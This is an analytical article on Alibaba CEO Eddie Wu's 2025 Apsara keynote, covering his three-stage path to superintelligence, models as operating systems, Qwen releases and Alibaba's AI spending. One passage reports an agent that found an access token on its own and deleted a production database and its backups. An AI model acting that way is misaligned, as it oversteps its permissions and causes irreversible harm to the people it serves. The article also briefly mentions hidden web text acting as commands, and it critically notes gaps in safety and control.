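# Eddie Wu's three-stage path to artificial superintelligence, set out at the Apsara Conference in September 2025

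## The three stages Wu described in September 2025

Eddie Wu (吴泳铭, Wu Yongming) is chief executive of Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and technology company, and head of its cloud computing business, Alibaba Cloud. On 24 September 2025 he gave the keynote at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual technology conference in Hangzhou, and described three stages on the way to artificial superintelligence. AI first learns from humans, he said, then assists them, and finally surpasses them by improving itself. Wu placed the industry in the second stage as of 2025.

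Wu began as a programmer. According to Chongqing Shangbao's *马云最信任的那个男人走向前台* (2023), he graduated in computing from Zhejiang University of Technology in 1996, joined Jack Ma's early internet company China Yellow Pages, and three years later was the youngest of the "Eighteen Arhats" who founded Alibaba with Ma. He seldom speaks in public. In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the writer Afra called his Apsara keynote the first serious advocacy of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company.

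Alibaba Cloud rents out computing power, storage and databases, and sells access to AI models, mainly Alibaba's own Qwen family. According to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025), the research firm Omdia put Alibaba Cloud's share of China's AI cloud market at 35.8% in the first half of 2025, more than the next three companies combined. Wu therefore has a commercial interest in his forecast coming true and in customers believing it.

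A large language model, or "model" for short, is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. It reads and writes in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Cloud companies charge by the token, and Qianjiang Evening News (2024) reported that Alibaba Cloud's lowest price in 2024 was half a yuan per million. An agent is a model with a goal and a set of tools. Zhejiang Daily's *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用”* (2026) explains that a chatbot only answers questions, while an agent breaks the goal into tasks, plans the steps and calls the tools itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in Wu's usage, is a system with general cognitive abilities at human level. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that surpasses humans and can improve itself. These two properties need not go together, since a system might outdo people at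 most things and still depend on engineers for its next version.

At the 2024 conference, Wu said that the shift towards AGI was still at an early stage and that AI's greatest promise was in taking over the digital world and changing the physical one, rather than on the phone screen. In his 2025 speech, he laid out that ambition as a sequence of stages.

Two English versions of Wu's speech circulate. The longer is in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. Afra presents the other as the complete address, but it lacks several relevant passages: the statement that autonomous action is "the stage we are in today", two examples from the car industry, and the words "We are optimistic about the future." A Chinese news report, Li (2025), *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, supports the longer version on the current stage and on one of the car examples, which Afra's own commentary also retells. The only other source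 for the sentence about optimism is another English summary, 21CTO's *Charting the Path to Superintelligent AI*. Both versions have Wu calling AGI "inevitable". Li's Chinese is 确定性事件, an event that is certain, so the translators did not exaggerate the claim. The shorter version is probably an abridgement, so the account below follows the longer one.

### Learning from humans, then assisting them

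Wu called the first stage emergent intelligence (智能涌现), with the motto "learning from humans" (学习人). Over several decades the internet turned nearly all human knowledge into digital text. The intelligence was "emergent" because models trained on this text developed general abilities that nobody had programmed individually. They could converse, work out what a person wanted and answer questions, and they gradually learned to reason over several steps. As evidence, Wu said that AI had gone from high-school to doctoral level in a few years and had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils.

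The second stage is autonomous action (自主行动), with the motto "assisting humans" (辅助人). People still set the goals, but AI breaks them down, uses and makes tools, and acts on both the digital and the physical world. Tool use is central to Wu's account of this stage. A model on its own only produces text, so it needs tools to have effects outside the conversation. To use a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format, such as for a web search or a change to a database. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Wu compared AI's use of tools to the point at which early humans began to make tools and their evolution sped up.

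Coding comes next in his account because a model can only call tools that have been built, and one that writes and tests programs can build the tools it lacks. Wu conceded that the agents of 2025 mostly handled short, standardised jobs, and he called coding ability the critical factor for longer and more complex ones. With it, he said, agents could in theory solve "infinitely complex problems" by working as a team of engineers does. He also expected that anyone would be able to create an agent by describing it in their native language, which fits his claim that models will become the next operating system.

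The qualifier "in theory" matters because code extends what an agent can do but does not give it knowledge of how a particular business works. A year later Chen Yusen, an Alibaba vice-president, said the practical difficulty was that AI was clever but did not understand the business, and that data was the key to putting agents to use. Zhejiang Daily gave the example of the tea-shop chain Guming, where an agent helps to teach new drinks to nearly ten thousand staff. The agent draws on the company's accumulated knowledge of recipes, machines and customers, which programming skill alone could not have produced.

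Wu's scheme allows for this difficulty. He expected agents and robots to outnumber people one day, and said that through them AI would connect to most real-world situations and their data, "creating the conditions for future evolution". So assisting humans is useful in itself and also lets AI collect the data it needs for the last stage.

### Self-iteration and its two conditions

The third stage is self-iteration (自我迭代), with the motto "surpassing humans" (超越人). Wu set two conditions for it.

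One is a connection to the full range of raw data from the real world. He said AI had advanced fastest in content creation, mathematics and coding because humans define the knowledge in those fields and express all of it in text, which makes the text itself the raw data. In most other fields a model has only what people have written about the world, which Wu called second-hand data. His example was a car company's chief executive planning next year's product, who relies on user surveys and internal brainstorming to decide which features to add or keep. An AI that receives the same surveys is no better placed to decide, but Wu argued that with all of the vehicle's underlying data, it could design a far better car than human teams could through discussion.

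Wu drew a parallel with self-driving cars. In older systems, engineers wrote rules for how the car should respond to what its sensors detected. An end-to-end system instead uses a neural network that learns to turn raw sensor signals into driving decisions, with no hand-written rules in between. The British company Wayve, which Alex Kendall founded in 2017, adopted this approach early. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital credits Wayve with adapting to new cities and vehicles in weeks. Wu wanted AI in general to make the same change, learning less from rules that people have already distilled and more from direct contact with the world.

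The other condition is self-learning, a term Wu used for two different processes. In the first, models build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data into training and upgrade their own architecture, so that AI takes over the work of AI engineers and produces a better successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In the second, a model already in use keeps learning from its experience. Every interaction acts as a small round of training, and every piece of feedback adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A company could have either process without the other, since an automated laboratory might release a fixed model every month, while a model that kept learning in use might never change its own design. Wu did not separate the two, and concluded that countless cycles of action and feedback would yield an early form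 of ASI.

His colleague Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, was more reserved about how much work remained. In an interview that Li cites, Zhou said AI had made breakthroughs in tool use and complex reasoning, but that self-iteration still required solutions for obtaining raw data, for memory across text, sound and images, and for feedback that a system can generate on its own. These open problems roughly match Wu's two conditions.

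### Whether second-hand data sets a ceiling

Wu argues for raw data on the grounds that people's descriptions of the world contain less than the world does, so a model that learns only from descriptions cannot go beyond the people who wrote them. The premise is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. No one has read more than a small fraction of what humanity has written, and a model that combines results from thousands of specialists may find a connection that they all missed. The written record cannot supply a measurement that nobody took, so second-hand data does limit a model, but not necessarily to the level of any one person, even the best.

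Wu's explanation of the progress in mathematics and coding is incomplete. A proof, unlike a car, consists of text, but a machine can also check it, just as it can run a program to see whether it passes its tests. A model can therefore make many attempts and train on the ones that succeed, so its supply of data does not end when human writing runs out. Yang (2026), in *从通用人工智能到超级人工智能还有多远*, a review of routes from AGI to ASI, argues that systems can get past the exhaustion of human text only by generating data just beyond their present ability, with an objective standard for verifying it. Yang also warns that generated data without an outside check tends to degrade a model as errors accumulate. Content creation, the remaining field on Wu's list, has no such check, and it is much less clear what surpassing humans would mean there.

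In fields with reliable checks, a model isn't obviously limited to human-level performance and doesn't need sensors. Building AI is largely mathematics and code, so self-learning in the engineering sense could begin long before anyone connects a model to the physical world. Li (2026) writes in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* that Alibaba later reported roughly such a case, in which its Qwen3.8-Max built its own training data and went through 33 effective rounds of improvement without human involvement. Raw data and self-learning look more like separate tracks than joint foundations of one stage, as Wu presented them, because self-learning can advance before access to raw data does.

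Wu's argument is stronger for the physical sciences and for products like cars. Yang points out that today's networks fit statistics to material that people have already sorted into concepts, and have never had to extract an idea such as mass or causation from messy sensor signals. If they cannot do that, high test scores may reflect skill within existing knowledge without showing that they can find new laws. Yang adds that more computing power does not shorten chemical reactions or physical trials, which limits how fast a system can learn from the world. Wu did not mention this constraint.

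The car executive's problem is also harder than Wu made it sound. Data from vehicles on the road can show how people brake and which buttons they never press, but only in cars that already exist. Surveys have faults, but they are closer than sensor logs to first-hand evidence of whether buyers would want a feature that no car has yet.

### Whether feedback leads past human ability

Others in AI were also looking beyond human text. Two weeks before the keynote, Richard Sutton, a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, told a conference in Shanghai that AI was starting to reach the limits of human data and that an "era of experience", centred on continual learning, had more potential. China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) reported his complaint that current systems learn to predict words and labels that humans made. In July, Wang Xiaogang, co-founder of the Chinese AI company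 SenseTime, argued in an interview with Zhang (2025), *Cars Will Fuel AI's Leap to Robots Once Internet Data 'Drained Dry'*, that cars would become a continuous source of physical-world data once developers had used up the data on the internet. SenseTime develops driving systems, so Wang, like Wu, was describing a future that suited his company.

Self-driving is a good test of the idea because Wu chose the example himself. An end-to-end system takes in raw sensor data, but if it learns by copying human drivers, it still learns what to do from humans. SenseTime made this distinction in early 2025, when it presented a driving system that practises inside a simulated world. 42HOW's *商汤新自动驾驶技术能超越人类吗* (2025) reports the company's reasoning that moving from imitation to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and keeps those that score well, could let end-to-end driving exceed human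 performance. On this view, the gain over human drivers would come from trial and scoring in the simulator, which raw data helps to build.

Later results point the same way but do not settle the matter. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project on further training for driving models, reports a 45.5% reduction in collisions in an industrial simulation and a road test of about 200 kilometres in which no human had to take over. This is evidence that practice improves a driving model, but not that the model drives better than people, who ordinarily go far more than 200 kilometres between accidents.

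Feedback makes a system better at whatever the feedback measures. A system scored by a proof checker can surpass human ability, because the checker accepts any valid proof, whether or not a human could have found it. If the score is a customer's approval, the system gets better at winning approval. Wu did not say who or what would provide the "real-time feedback" he spoke of, though that would largely determine what the system learns to do well.

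"Countless cycles" of self-improvement do not guarantee that a system will pass human level, because each cycle may add less than the one before. Suppose the first cycle adds ten points to some measure of ability, and each later cycle adds half as much as the previous one. The total gain approaches 10 / (1 − ½) = 20 points but never exceeds it, so the system passes human level only if it starts less than 20 points below that level. If each cycle adds at least as much as the last, the total grows without limit. Yang cites research in the economics of innovation which suggests that, as knowledge grows more complex, it takes exponentially more research effort to keep up the same rate of results. AI systems may supply the additional effort, but nobody knows whether it will be enough.

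Wu spoke of a "singularity", after which technological progress would exceed our imagination. He did not weigh whether a single sudden explosion of intelligence was more likely than a series of AI-driven advances that change society over time. ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026), a discussion note that draws on work by Google DeepMind, considers the sudden explosion less likely, but stresses how uncertain any such forecast is.

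### Where AGI falls

None of the three stages leading to ASI is named AGI, and reporters placed AGI at different points in the sequence. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) gave the first stage as "general intelligence", which would mean that AGI, or something like it, had already been reached. Zhang (2025), writing for TMTPost, took the sequence to run from today's agents to AGI and then to ASI.

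The longer transcript favours TMTPost's reading. In it, Wu said that achieving AGI "now appears inevitable", which implies that it had not yet been achieved, and in the passage on autonomous action he called better coding "a necessary step on the path to AGI". So AGI should arrive during the second stage or at its end. The shorter version omits the remark about coding, so a reader could not work this out from that version alone. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) reports that six weeks later Wu labelled the second stage AGI and described it as a present reality. Little in the technology can have changed in that time, but the term was loose enough for him to apply it differently.

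KrASIA found the roadmap not entirely new and compared it to Google DeepMind's six levels of AGI, the last of which is "superhuman". The two are only partly alike, because DeepMind's levels rank how well a system performs, while Wu's stages describe where AI gets its knowledge and what it does for people. A system can be ranked by testing it, but it is harder to say when AI stopped learning from humans and began assisting them, and by Wu's description models in 2025 were doing both.

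### What the speech leaves out

Wu gave no date for any stage. The only distant year he mentioned in the speech, 2032, was in a forecast of the energy use of Alibaba Cloud's data centres. Forrester's *Alibaba Cloud's Path To AI Native*, which discusses the same conference, says that ASI "may be a distant goal". Wu said nothing that confirms or contradicts this.

Wu also did not give a measurable threshold. "Surpassing humans" might mean outperforming an average person, the best specialist in each field, or all the specialists working together. Yang's review defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as reliably outperforming an organisation of tens of thousands of leading experts across almost every field. A system could therefore fit Wu's wording while falling well short of Yang's definition of ASI.

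The largest gap in Wu's account is safety. He described systems that redesign themselves and whose parameters change with every interaction, but he did not say how anyone would keep them safe. This omission is serious because developers usually test a model before releasing it, and the results soon stop applying if the model rewrites itself in use. Wu came closest to the subject when he said future models would "correct biases" by themselves, which would leave the system to check itself. He mentioned privacy only as a weakness of today's practice of accessing models through the cloud.

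Alibaba Cloud's conference programme included a heading for AI安全与全面治理 (AI safety and comprehensive governance) among its sessions on productivity in companies. 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and "security" is probably closer here. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in an interview with a People's Daily commentator that safety should be the top priority in any work on superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts under the words "Better slow than sorry".

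Wu was optimistic about how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. He said programmers could already give one instruction and find a working system the next morning. This practice, in which a person describes software and a model writes it, is called "vibe coding", and Wu expected it to spread to all work as "vibe working". He said each person might one day have the equivalent of 100 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, working for them around the clock, and ten hours of work could yield ten or a hundred times the output. In his view, ASI would multiply mental power as electricity had multiplied physical power. He added that every earlier leap in productivity had created new demands, and according to Li, he held that AI would not replace people.

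The argument from history is reasonable about jobs, but it has no bearing on control, because electricity has no goals and does not redesign the grid. In Wu's second stage, under the motto of assisting humans, a person instructs and the machine delivers. He carried this relationship over into the third stage without explaining why a system that surpasses people and directs its own development would keep taking their instructions. The philosopher Yang (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, objects to this kind of continuity in general. In Yang's view, the path from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence has breaks in it, and at one of them AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent in its own right.

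## The claim that language models will be the next operating system, and the launch of Qwen3-Max

After setting out his three stages, Wu discussed what they would mean for the computer industry. He predicted that large models will be the next operating system and that a "super AI cloud" will be the next computer. An operating system, such as Windows, Linux or Android, is the software between a computer's hardware and the programs people use. It schedules programs, divides memory among them, and controls their access to files and devices. Wu expected models to sit in a similar position between users, software and AI computing power.

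### The analogy, part by part

In the Geopolitechs transcript, Wu matched five parts of conventional computing to parts of an AI system. Among them, natural language becomes the programming language, because a person can describe a program instead of writing it. Agents become the software, and context, the text available to a model while it works, becomes the memory.

The other two parts are protocols, or agreed formats for messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the American AI company Anthropic, connects models to outside tools and data. *The next wave of AI is more than just models*, by the Canadian pension fund OTPP, describes it as an emerging industry standard. Wu compared it to a PC's bus, the shared wiring that connects the processor to other components. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents interact with one another, much as application programming interfaces (APIs) do for ordinary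 programs. According to Alibaba Cloud's *除了MCP我们还有什么?*, a post on its developer site, Google launched A2A in 2025 with more than 50 other companies, and each agent publishes a file listing what it can do.

In the Alibaba Cloud slides *AI 应用（AI Agent）开发新范式*, Ji Yuan (计缘) assigns planning to the model and tool use to the agent program. Suppose a shop manager types, "See how the blue umbrella is selling and reorder enough for next month." The agent program sends the model this sentence with a list of the available tools. The model writes a request for last month's sales and the current stock, which the agent program passes to the shop's database through MCP. The database returns 1,200 sold and 400 in stock, and the agent program adds both figures to the context. The model calculates that the shop needs 800 more and drafts an order, which could go to the supplier by A2A if the supplier also has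 an agent. GPUs in a data centre run the model, while ordinary processors run the database and the agent program.

The example also shows a weakness of programming in natural language. The manager never defined "enough", so the model used last month's sales as its estimate for next month's. In a conventional programming language, somebody would have had to choose a rule.

A language model's context is limited, like the memory that an operating system manages in a conventional computer. Alibaba Cloud's *CodeGenius Memory* describes a coding agent that at first kept only the last five rounds of conversation, so it lost track of earlier work during complex jobs. Keeping everything slowed the model down, raised costs and made useful information harder to find, so the developers built a separate system to compress and organise the context.

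### Earlier versions, and what Wu meant

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was already comparing language models to operating systems in 2023. According to Seven Mental's *LLM OS*, he likened the model to a processor and its context window (the most text it can take in at once) to working memory. He placed the technology at a stage like the 1960s, when computing was centralised and the personal computer had not arrived. Wu similarly compared today's use of models through APIs to the mainframe era. He expected models to run on every kind of device, with lasting memory.

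Chinese writers had also used the idea. A May 2023 post on the website of MindSpore, Huawei's AI software framework, was titled *大模型“吞噬”应用和生态* ("Large models 'devour' applications and ecosystems"). *大模型及其发展趋势*, a text from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, describes ChatGPT as the formal arrival of AI's operating system, comparable to Windows and Linux on PCs or iOS and Android on phones.

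The English versions of Wu's speech differ on whether he said models would replace existing operating systems. In the Geopolitechs transcript, models will "replace today's OS". GMT8 Press' *Wu Yongming* (2025), a news item from the same day, quotes him as saying that models will not replace Windows or Linux but will take on "the position of existing operating systems". 21CTO uses both "replacing" and "inheriting the role". The Chinese wording in Li's 2025 report is only 大模型是下一代操作系统, "large models are the next-generation operating system", which fits either reading.

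Wu probably meant that models would take over the role of today's operating systems, so that people would deal mainly with the model while Windows or Linux kept running underneath. Two of the three English versions mention a role or position, and a translator could easily shorten a Chinese phrase about taking the position of today's systems to "replace". The explicit denial is less certain, since it appears only in the GMT8 Press item.

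### Hardware, isolation and permissions

Taken literally, the analogy fails because language models don't do the main jobs of an operating system. When thousands of people use a model at once, conventional scheduling software decides whose request runs on which GPU. Agents also need to be kept from interfering with each other's work, so each can run its code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can't affect anything outside. At a forum it held in July 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it could start about 100,000 sandboxes a minute, according to Zhao Ying (赵颖) in *阿里云WAIC论坛*.

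Managing permissions is the hardest of these jobs to entrust to a model. An operating system, with help from the hardware, keeps its own instructions separate from those of the programs it runs. A model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, so a sentence hidden in a web page can act as a command. Models also exceed their instructions without any attacker. Yicai (2026), in *吴泳铭说“代表性产品还没出现”*, describes an April 2026 incident in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble with a credential in a test environment. The agent found an access token on its own and used it to delete a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Yicai blames the token's permissions and the poor separation of the systems as well as the model's decision. A token that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion.

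Designers of AI-centred operating systems have kept the conventional parts. *AIOS综述* (Wu Qingbo, Wu Fuhui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that still has a kernel, which controls the hardware, and core services for scheduling, memory and security, with the AI software on top. Most of the authors work for Kylin Software, which makes operating systems and so has an interest in keeping them, but Alibaba Cloud divides the work in a similar way. Yicai reports that in September 2026 the company presented an architecture of three layers: the model, the "harness" (the software that runs the model as an agent) and the context. In Yicai's own analysis, identity and permission systems control what an agent may see and do, and the model is "only one layer".

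Mark Collier, executive director of the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, said more directly at the July forum that the model was the agent's brain but "no longer the only core". Collier was a guest and not speaking for Alibaba. He expected companies to use several models at once, which would require agents that do not depend on any particular one. A component that a company can swap so easily is closer to the processor in Karpathy's version than to an operating system. It also gives its maker less power over customers than Windows gave Microsoft, because much of the commercial value of Windows came from programs that ran on nothing else.

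The looser claim, that models will become the layer people interact with, has held up better. In September 2026 Alibaba introduced Qwen Intelligence, a package for phone makers that ranges from models adapted to phones to finished agents. In Alibaba's announcement, *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*, Karen Zhang (2026) says the agents can handle complex tasks across several apps. HONOR was the first company to adopt the package, for its Magic9 series and its Robot Phone. A user could then state a goal without opening each app in turn, but the phone would still have its apps and its existing operating system, which HONOR has long based on Android.

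Wu's forecast that models would "consume software" has come partly true. He expected agents made on demand to replace most commercial programs, and the number of potential developers to grow from tens of millions to hundreds of millions. Zhao reports that by July 2026, more than ten thousand people a day were making and publishing applications on Meoo, Alibaba's tool for building software from a description, and that most had no technical background.

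But agents also use conventional software heavily. Alibaba Cloud's database chief told the forum that customers had created about 40,000 databases with PostgreSQL, a long-established program, over five years, and that agents had then created about 120,000 in a few months. In a more moderate forecast, which Xinmin (2025) published twelve days before Wu's speech, the investor Zhu Xiaohu expected AI to replace tools for building software with little or no code, and the market for collaboration software to shrink but survive. So far the evidence fits Zhu's forecast better than Wu's.

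### The super AI cloud

Wu's second prediction follows from the first, because an operating system needs a machine to run on. He had in mind data centres whose chips, storage, databases and networks work together as one computer. GPUs would do most of the computing, because running a model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do many of these multiplications at once. Wu expected each person to have dozens or even hundreds of agents working around the clock, which would take millions of GPUs and CPUs. Alibaba Cloud's *Highlights from Apsara Conference 2025* says the company's existing Lingjun platform combines 100,000 GPUs and achieves 99% effective training time. That figure is hard to reach because some part of a cluster that size is nearly always failing.

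Wu concluded from these requirements that the world might have only five or six such clouds. Reports differ on how firmly he said this. Geopolitechs uses "may", Li's Chinese text uses 仅会有 ("there will only be"), and TechNode wrote that five or six would "dominate", which leaves room for smaller ones.

The argument is strongest for training the largest models, which most companies can't afford to do. It is weaker for using models, since a company can run a small one on a few of its own machines. Wu expected models to run on all kinds of devices and wanted Qwen to be open, both of which would reduce people's dependence on a few cloud providers. Open models can still bring Alibaba paying customers, since Li reported on launch day that many companies run Qwen's on Alibaba Cloud.

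Zhang reported that Wu repeated the claim about the super AI cloud at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. By September 2026 Wu was relying more on another comparison, which he had also used in 2025. He called tokens the electricity of the AI era and chips the generators, according to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭* (2026), and the cloud the grid, according to Li's 2026 report. He now said that the typical products of the new era had not yet appeared, and he compared AI coding to the electric light of 1882, which mostly replaced oil lamps and candles.

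The two comparisons imply different markets. Electricity is the same whoever generates it, so suppliers compete on price, whereas customers stay with an operating system because their programs depend on it. According to Seven Mental's summary, Karpathy considered the operating system the closer match because a growing body of software depends on models. The interchangeable models Collier describes would make the market more like the one for electricity.

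### Qwen3-Max and its scores

On the day of the speech, Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, with on the order of a trillion parameters. Geopolitechs reproduces the launch text, which reports results for two versions of the model.

A preview of the first version, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, ranked third on LMArena's text leaderboard, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. LMArena shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and ranks models by which answers people prefer, so a high rank reflects a pleasing style as well as accuracy.

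The other version, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, reasons at length before answering and was still in training. It scored 100% on AIME 25, the 2025 edition of an American mathematics exam for strong school pupils, and on problems from HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. Alibaba gave the model tools and extra computation for these tests. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that can run programs can often search for the answer or check it. Extra computation typically allows more attempts or longer reasoning.

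Press reports blurred the distinction. Li reported on launch day that Qwen3-Max had entered the world's top three with its perfect mathematics score, although the ranking came from users' votes and the score from a version nobody could yet use. In a longer report from the same conference, Li cited the AIME result as proof that Wu's first stage, learning from humans, had matured. Because the model had tools, the result is at least as good an example of the second stage.

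Reports also conflict on whether Alibaba released the model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy. Geopolitechs introduces Qwen3-Max as Alibaba's largest "open-source model", but the launch text beneath describes it only as the biggest and most capable model the company had built. That text lists access through Alibaba Cloud's API and the Qwen Chat website, with no download. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, implies that earlier Qwen flagships were open. Some may have been, but the launch terms suggest that Qwen3-Max was closed from the start.

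### Qwen as the "Android" of AI

If so, Alibaba was withholding its best model on the day Wu promised openness. He said that Alibaba had chosen to make Qwen open so that it would become the "Android" of the AI era, and that open models would create far more value than closed ones and be used in far more settings. Google gives away Android's basic code, phone makers adapt it, and developers write apps that run on many brands of phone.

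Qwen's open models have spread quickly. In the 2025 speech Wu counted more than 300 open models, 600 million downloads and 170,000 derivatives, which are versions adapted by other developers. A year later, according to Li's 2026 report, there were more than 460 models, 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives. Downloads had grown fivefold, while derivatives had not quite doubled. The number of derivatives is the better measure of an Android-like following, because adapting a model takes work, whereas automated systems can download the same file repeatedly. Li also reports that in September 2026 Qwen3.8-27B overtook DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 to become the most popular open model in the history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

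Alibaba released its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, with closed weights, however. The model came out on 16 November 2026, priced at $1.50 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, uses only some of them for each request, and accepts up to a million tokens at once. Its results on coding tests were mixed. In Alibaba's charts, Stan reports, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on DeepSWE v1.1, just above the 74.2 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5, below Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 67.2.

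Alibaba still plans to release smaller Qwen4 models openly, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Android is also only partly open, since Google keeps its app store and many of its own apps closed. But the open part of Android is a working operating system, whereas Alibaba is keeping back the most capable version of what it says it is sharing. Developers can build on the smaller models without Alibaba's permission, but for the flagship they depend on the prices and terms of its cloud.

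## The spending pledge beyond RMB 380 billion and the reaction to it

Building one of the five or six super AI clouds that Wu foresaw would be expensive. On 24 February 2025, seven months before his speech, Alibaba had already pledged to invest at least RMB 380 billion (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. According to Fortune's *Alibaba pledges over $50 billion in new AI and cloud investment* (2025), this was more than the company had spent on AI and the cloud in the previous decade. Alibaba did not say how it would divide the money.

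### What Wu added in September

Wu told the Apsara Conference that the industry's demand for AI infrastructure had far exceeded Alibaba's expectations. He said the company was going ahead with the RMB 380 billion in spending and had a "plan to add more". *Alibaba Stock Surges Over 8% on Spending Boost and AI Partnership* (Li Dan, 2025) notes that he did not set a new total. The change was formally small, since a plan for "at least" RMB 380 billion already allowed for more. Investors could now expect Alibaba to exceed the minimum, but they didn't know by how much. Afra's shorter text of the speech gives the original figure but omits the promise to add more.

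Wu also forecast that the world would invest more than $4 trillion in AI over the next five years, or about $800 billion a year. Alibaba's original plan comes to roughly $18 billion a year, about 2% of that. The $4 trillion presumably covers much more than the largest clouds, but 2% is still a modest share for a company that intends to own one of the five or six largest. ChinaTalk's editor, introducing Afra's column, called Alibaba China's biggest AI spender but said its budget was small compared with those of the American cloud companies.

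Wu quantified the expansion in energy instead of money, saying that Alibaba Cloud's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. That is average growth of about 26% a year. He did not say how much energy they had used in 2022. Three of the ten years had already passed, so his listeners could not tell how much of the growth was still to come.

### The rise in the shares

Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 9.7% in Hong Kong during the day, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives. Li Dan reports that in New York they rose by as much as 10.5% and closed 8.2% higher, their highest close since October 2021.

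Investors had other news to react to. On the same day, Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max and announced a partnership with the American chipmaker Nvidia, under which Alibaba's cloud would offer Nvidia's tools for developing robots and driverless cars. Alibaba also said it would open its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands within a year, and planned more in Mexico, South Korea, Japan, Malaysia and Dubai. Two days earlier, Ark Investment Management, Cathie Wood's American firm, had disclosed that two of its funds had bought Alibaba shares for the first time in four years. Alibaba's share price had already more than doubled since January.

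One day's price movement cannot show how much each of these contributed. But shares in ACM Research (Shanghai) rose 15% and Naura 10%, and both companies make equipment for chip factories. They stand to gain if Alibaba spends more on Chinese chips, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, so the spending pledge probably raised Alibaba's share price more than the roadmap did. ChinaTalk's editor thought Wu was sincere, but similarly attributed Alibaba's new way of talking more to the market's enthusiasm for cloud growth and AI spending than to belief.

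### Whether the money would come back

Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the enlarged plan was unlikely to earn a meaningful return, and wrote that AI would remain "more a driver of sentiment than incremental earnings". They pointed to Alibaba's free cash flow, which is roughly the cash a business generates minus what it spends on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. In the quarter to June 2025, it swung to an outflow of $2.6 billion as that spending more than tripled to RMB 38.6 billion.

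Vey-Sern Ling of the Swiss bank Union Bancaire Privée, by contrast, saw the bigger budget as a sign of good demand, arguing that companies invest more only when they can see the returns more clearly. Angelo Zino of the research firm CFRA conceded that the spending could hold back free cash flow, but expected it to speed up revenue growth and kept a "buy" rating on the shares.

Ling's argument leaves out that a company expecting only five or six clouds to survive has a reason to build early, even if it cannot yet see the returns, because it fears being left out. But a cash outflow is weak evidence of a bad investment, because a data centre costs most before it serves its first customer. Ling had the better evidence at the time, since Alibaba's cloud revenue had just grown 26% in a quarter, faster than analysts had forecast.

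### What the China analysts made of it

In *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, published ten days after Wu spoke, NBC News (2025) asked several specialists on China how seriously to take his speech. NBC News described Alibaba as the first established Chinese technology giant to invoke AGI and ASI explicitly. Wu had already talked about AGI at the 2024 conference, so only the reference to ASI was new.

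Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, rejected the common view that China cares only about applying AI while the United States pursues AGI. She said some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had been interested in superintelligence "for a long time", although the interest was mainly at smaller companies such as DeepSeek. Afra Wang, the ChinaTalk columnist, again said such talk was new among the biggest companies. The two views are compatible, because an idea already familiar to researchers and start-ups had reached the chief executive of a company with the money to build data centres for it.

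Irene Zhang, an editor at ChinaTalk, said Wu's vision of AGI and ASI was "directly based on Alibaba's business model", and called the company's strategy and its stated beliefs symbiotic. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said, "in reality, they're selling cloud services."

Neither comment shows that Wu was insincere, since a person can believe a forecast that is also good for business. But Alibaba's later explanations of its spending fit Sheehan's reading, because they don't depend on any view about superintelligence. In its results for the quarter to June 2026, Alibaba (2026) attributed the rise in capital expenditure to customer demand, the timing of purchases, the computing needs of agents and more expensive chip components.

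### Half the money in sixteen months

By the end of June 2026, Alibaba had spent RMB 190 billion under the plan, according to National Business Daily's *阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (2026). That was half of the planned RMB 380 billion, spent in about 16 of the 36 months. Alibaba had been spending nearly RMB 12 billion a month, more than the 10.6 billion a month it needed to reach the total on schedule.

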